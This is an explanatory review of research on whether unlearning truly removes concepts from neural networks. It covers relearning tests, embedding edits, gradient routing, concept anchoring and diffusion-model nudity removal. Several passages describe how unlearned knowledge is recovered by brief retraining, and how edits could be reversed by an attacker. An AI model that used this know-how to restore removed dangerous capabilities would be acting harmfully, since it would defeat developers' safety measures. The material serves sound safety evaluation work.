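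When DistilBERT was retrained after the pruning, other neurons took over from the pruned ones. Before the pruning, its last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but after retraining the largest share was two layers earlier. The replacements tended to be neurons that had already responded to something similar. One had been most active on words such as "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After retraining it responded to "Maltese", "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and later to "Bronze" again.

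This shows that deleting a concept's neurons doesn't stop a network from representing the concept with other neurons. It is much weaker evidence that any of the concept survived the pruning, because the retraining data contained labelled place names and DistilBERT had needed only three passes to learn the task originally. The comparison with random pruning, in a small version of GPT-2, is also odd.

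| Half of the neurons pruned | F1 before | After pruning | After 2 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most responsive to place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| Random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Pruning concept neurons did much less damage than pruning random ones, so the model had less to recover. It also finished well above its original score, which means it was still learning the task, not just regaining what it had lost. Both results give reason to doubt Lo and colleagues' view that the faster recovery in the first row is a special consequence of pruning concept neurons.

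### Facts that can't be guessed from each other

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on others. They avoid measuring how quickly the model relearns. They point out that nobody knows how many steps should count as fast, and that some methods are designed to slow further training.

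They begin with a strict definition. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the fact is really gone, then the model's weights should be no different, except by chance, from what they would have been if the true answer were 1949. In symbols, the requirement is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

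Nobody can directly compute how much unlearned information remains in a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the remaining 157. The retraining can't teach the model the answers to those 157, so if it starts getting them right, the unlearning had only hidden the answers.

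The control used invented people with random birth years. After retraining on some of these birth years, a model that had not previously learned any of them scored at most 31.2% on test questions about the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The main results compare two models after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

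Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama 3 8B. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88%. A model that knows nothing would still get 25% by guessing, so its recovery rate would be 31% if the original model scored 80%. These results are for mild unlearning, where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other questions, but retraining often brought the facts back after much harsher unlearning too.

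The invented birthdays, which the researchers first had to teach the model in a short extra round of training, gave a different result. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, as expected for a model that had lost the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that such brief training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments with invented facts, such as the family trees of Wu and colleagues, may make unlearning look more durable than it is for real knowledge.

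A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some birthdays while still answering questions about others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%. This suggests the test can detect hidden facts, although hiding that arises naturally might be harder to undo. The test also doesn't work for abilities such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

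### Reviving a concept by training on something else

Deeb and Roger retrained on facts from the same unlearned set. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether a concept can return when the further training doesn't involve it. Their networks have only two layers, so the researchers can read from the weights what each network has learned.

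Each network receives a list of variables that are on or off and learns a formula made of several clauses. It should answer "yes" if any clause is satisfied. One clause might be satisfied when variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on. A clause is like a concept in the classical theory, with each variable as a necessary condition. Some neurons detect clauses, while others suppress false alarms.

Kodama and colleagues removed one or two clauses using gradient ascent, the task-vector method or distillation. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one, using only data without the target. After each removal, they trained the network for up to 60 more epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it could again detect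 at least 80% of cases that satisfied the target clause. The table shows the median number of epochs for the runs that reached this level, with the share of runs that never did in brackets.

| Removal method | Further training on the target only | On all clauses | On other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs (0%) | 9 (0%) | 37 (54%) |
| Task vector | 10 (0%) | 10 (0%) | 14 (17%) |
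| Distillation | 17 (0%) | none succeeded (100%) | none succeeded (100%) |

Training on other clauses restored the target in nearly half of the runs after gradient ascent and in most runs after the task-vector method. Both methods had barely changed the weights. On a scale where 0 means a clause's weights point in the same direction as before and 1 means they are at right angles to their old direction, these networks scored between 0 and 0.02. The distilled networks scored about 1 because they had learned their own encoding.

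The distilled networks are also close to the control that never learned the concept. They needed 17 epochs to learn the target clause from examples, while the other networks needed 7 and 10, which suggests that the other networks retained roughly half of what they had learned about the clause. Surprisingly, the distilled networks failed to learn the target clause when trained on data for all clauses, including the target. Kodama and colleagues suggest that a network organised around the other clauses has difficulty fitting in another one. The distilled networks might still have learned it with more than 60 epochs of training.

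In those runs the clauses had no variables in common. When they shared some, training on the other clauses revived the target more easily. The rate at which it failed to do so fell from 54% to 17% after gradient ascent and from 17% to zero after the task-vector method, and 6% of even the distilled networks recovered the target. A concept therefore seems harder to remove permanently when it shares component features with concepts the network keeps. For example, if a model must still recognise zebras, further training on zebras may help to bring back tigers.

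Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the revival. Further training might move the weights at random until the clause happens to work again, or it might reverse the change that removal made. To distinguish these, they measured the share of the weights' movement during further training that lay along the line on which removal had moved them. When the further training used only other clauses, the average share for the target clause was between 0.98 and 1.00. Random movement would give an average of about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses with four to eight variables.

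The reversal may be less specific than the measure suggests, though random drift clearly doesn't explain it. The variables in a clause play identical roles, so removal probably weakens all their weights together. Any later change that strengthened them together would also score close to 1, even if it wasn't restoring that clause in particular.

In language models, both the form and the subject of the further training seem to matter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that sentences structured like the unlearned ones revive them more than sentences on the same topic do. If a model has unlearned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, then "Maria Lopez's child is Tom Reed" might do more to bring the fact back than a paragraph about Camila's career. This may partly explain why Deeb and Roger's retraining works so well, since they retrain and test with questions in the same format.

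At least one method is less fragile. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested an unlearning method called JensUn++ by training the models further on the knowledge they were meant to keep, and the forgotten knowledge didn't resurface. An ordinary user might train a model this way, but an attacker would train it on the forgotten subject itself.

### Editing the words as well as the layers

Most unlearning methods for language models change the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that these methods miss knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. The embedding for "Hogwarts" may already carry information about magic and schools. If so, a model with edited MLP blocks still receives that information whenever someone types the word,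 and further training only has to teach it to use that information again.

The EMBER method breaks each embedding into a sum of features, much as an SAE does with activations. It selects the features that are much stronger in words from texts about the concept than in words from neutral texts, uses a language model to check that they fit the concept, and subtracts them from the embeddings. If the embedding for "Harry" were 0.8 of a "Harry Potter" feature plus 1.1 of a "male first name" feature, EMBER would remove the first and leave the second. After such an edit, one model could still produce text about Prince Harry but no longer recognised Harry Potter. EMBER changed at most 174 embeddings for any concept, about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

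Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with several methods that edit MLP blocks. Two of the methods they tested start from SAE features but make permanent changes, unlike suppression at run time.

- CRISP finds SAE features that are strongly active on text about the concept and not on neutral text. It then trains the model to keep them quiet on the first kind of text and unchanged on the second.
- PISCES uses SAE features to edit the MLP weights directly, without any training. It mainly stops a model from writing about a concept. The model could still often pick the right answer from a list, so Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison.

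The experiment covered 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, World War II and cannabis, in two models. Each question had a multiple-choice version with four options and an open-ended version. Each edited model was then trained on a few paragraphs about the concept and tested again. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last row combines EMBER with a method that finds features in the MLP activations and projects them out of the weights.

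| Method | Chooses the right answer | Produces the right answer | Chooses it after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 84.4% | 67.1% | – |
| RMU | 22.8% | 4.2% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 8.1% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 4.8% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 10.8% | 52% |
| Projection with EMBER | 29.1% | 6.7% | 35% |

After CRISP, the model could produce hardly any of the answers but still chose the right one 36.9% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Guessing alone would score 25%, which explains part of the gap. After allowing for guessing, the model kept about 20% of its original ability to choose the answer but only about 7% of its ability to produce it. A developer who asked only open-ended questions would have overestimated how much CRISP removed.

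RMU is a more worrying case. It brought the model's score down to the level of guessing, which looks like complete removal, but training on a few paragraphs then raised the score to 70%. With EMBER, relearning raised the score only to 47%. Both models had practically the same score before relearning, so this difference is the best evidence that the embeddings matter.

The most durable combination reached only 35%, about half of what RMU and CRISP alone reached. EMBER doesn't account for all of that difference, since the method for editing the MLP blocks also differs. In Gemma 2 2B, the projection method with EMBER also recovered only 6 points, but it started at 37.7%, so it ended up no lower than CRISP with EMBER. It also reduced accuracy on neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy novels, from 92.4% to 76.4% in Llama.

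The relearning scores would be easier to interpret with a control. A few paragraphs about World War II would teach something even to a model never trained on the subject, so the 35% may include new learning as well as recovery. EMBER's edits also cover only English words, and they could be reversed. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, so someone with an intact copy of the output matrix could replace the edited embeddings with it.

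### Planning the removal during training

A developer who knows in advance which concepts are dangerous has better options than searching for them after training. The simplest is to filter texts about them out of the training data. If the filter catches everything, the resulting model is itself the control that never learned the concept. This is attractive because, in the experiment with invented birthdays, retraining on hundreds of other birthdays gave almost no help to a model that had never seen the tested ones. But Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat the training of a large model that already exists. Filtering also can't stop a model from learning the concept from a user's prompt or inferring it from the remaining texts, as GPT-3.5 inferred Paris from its distances to other cities.

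Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024, keeps dangerous texts in the training data but controls where the model stores what it learns from them. Normally every text can change every weight. With gradient routing, a text labelled as dangerous biology might change only a reserved group of neurons, which the developer deletes after training. The labels don't have to be perfect. But useful biology may end up in the same neurons, and deleting them then removes the useful knowledge too.

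Sparse Concept Anchoring, the technique behind *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, reserves a direction in activation space instead of a group of weights. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested it on a tiny network that compresses a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. During training, they labelled about 83 of 96,064 examples as red, and added a penalty that pulled those examples towards the first of the numbers:

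penalty = 1 − z·v

Here z is the network's activation, scaled to length 1, and v is the direction chosen for red. The penalty is zero when z equals v.

Projecting out this direction while the network ran removed red and left unrelated colours intact. To remove red permanently, Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed the weights that write and read the red dimension, but this damaged cyan, the opposite of red, as much as red. Because nothing had stopped the network from using the same dimension for other colours, they trained a second version with an extra penalty that pushed *every* colour out of the dimension early in training, before the pull on red became dominant. The table shows how much the reconstruction error rose.

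| Colour | Red projected out, unreserved dimension | Weights zeroed, unreserved dimension | Weights zeroed, reserved dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A selective removal should increase the error for each colour according to its similarity to red. This pattern explained 98% of the variation in error when the dimension was reserved, but only 37% when it was not. The error for red is also close to 0.33, the average error if the network replaced red, (1, 0, 0), with a random colour, since the average squared error in each of the three coordinates would be 1/3.

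The 98% comes from the most selective of the best networks in a set of 60. The average across all 60 was 86% (standard deviation 15 points). Fraser later reported solving this by choosing in advance which colour the network should produce instead of red. More importantly, neither the paper nor the post includes a test of how quickly red returns when the network is retrained. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that the deletion may leave traces that would help an attacker, because the network's activations before scaling could be unusually small for inputs that used to be red.

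The technique is also unproven in transformers. According to Manifund's funding page for the project, *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, Fraser had anchored red in a small transformer by about August 2026. The transformer learns equations such as "red + blue = purple", and anchoring hardly affected its accuracy. Fraser had not yet tried to remove red, and the page still had no removal results in mid-November. Removal could well be harder in the transformer than in the colour network, because later layers can recover red from the original words or from the rest of the equation.

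A later experiment will test the transformer on judging whether equations are true as well as on completing them. Fraser hopes suppression will spoil the completions but leave the judgments intact. That result would be useful for a model that should recognise dangerous behaviour without being able to produce it, but the removal would have failed by the test of use.

### When removal lasted

Removal lasted longest in networks whose weights had never held the concept, such as the distilled networks and the model that had never seen the birthdays. Editing an existing network worked better when the edit reached more of the places where the concept was stored, as with EMBER. In the logical-clause networks, editing also worked better when the removed concept shared nothing with the remaining ones.

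An edit can also last because it has badly damaged the model. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) took versions of Stable Diffusion that had unlearned nudity and trained a small add-on for each with a few nude images. The table shows how often a detector found nudity in pictures generated from a set of test prompts. The original model scored 100%. The last column measures how unrealistic each version's ordinary pictures were before the retraining, and the original scored 17.

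| Unlearning method | Nudity before retraining | After retraining | Unrealism of ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 55% | 81% | 17 |
| ESD | 20% | 68% | 18 |
| UCE | 22% | 37% | 17 |
| MACE | 9% | 25% | 18 |
| SalUn | 1% | 9% | 34 |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 7% | 233 |
| SHS | 0% | 0% | 129 |

The two methods that best resisted retraining had ruined the generator's other pictures. After EraseDiff, the generator produced clothed people whatever the prompt asked for. UCE and MACE are more encouraging because they resisted retraining much better than ESD without noticeably harming ordinary pictures. Some of the increase after retraining may again come from new learning.

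Longer training without a concept may also help remove it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* found that the longer a network had trained without the deleted rules, the longer it took to relearn them, and that the higher-level rules gradually lost their advantage over a random network. But the speech models of Plantinga and colleagues kept traces of a lost language even after training on the equivalent of thousands of hours of another. Those traces were in the earliest layers, which everything the model learned later depended on. Concepts may therefore be hardest to remove when the rest of the network depends on them.
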